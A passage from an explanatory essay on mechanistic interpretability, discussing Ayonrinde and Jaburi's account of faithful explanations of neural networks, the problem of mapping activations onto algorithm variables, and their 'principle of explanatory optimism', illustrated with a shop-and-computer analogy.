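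Their definition of faithfulness is harder to apply than the sorting table suggests, because someone first has to translate a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables. This translation raises the problem Sutter and colleagues found with powerful maps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. Even if they are right, many candidate explanations can pass the tests researchers have now, as Méloux's team found.

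They accept that the best explanation depends on what it is for. A rough account may be enough to steer a network's answers, while a guarantee about its behaviour needs much more precision. Whether an explanation is faithful still depends on what the system does. The shop can choose an explanation in terms of swaps or transistors, but one that describes swaps is faithful only if the computer swaps.

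All of this assumes that there is an account for people to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. They conjecture that when a network handles new cases well, it uses algorithms that humans can understand, and they say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true. If it is false for some networks, researchers could still write short programs that match those networks on every test so far, but they would learn of each exception only after a program made an error, as the shop did when its list came out wrong.
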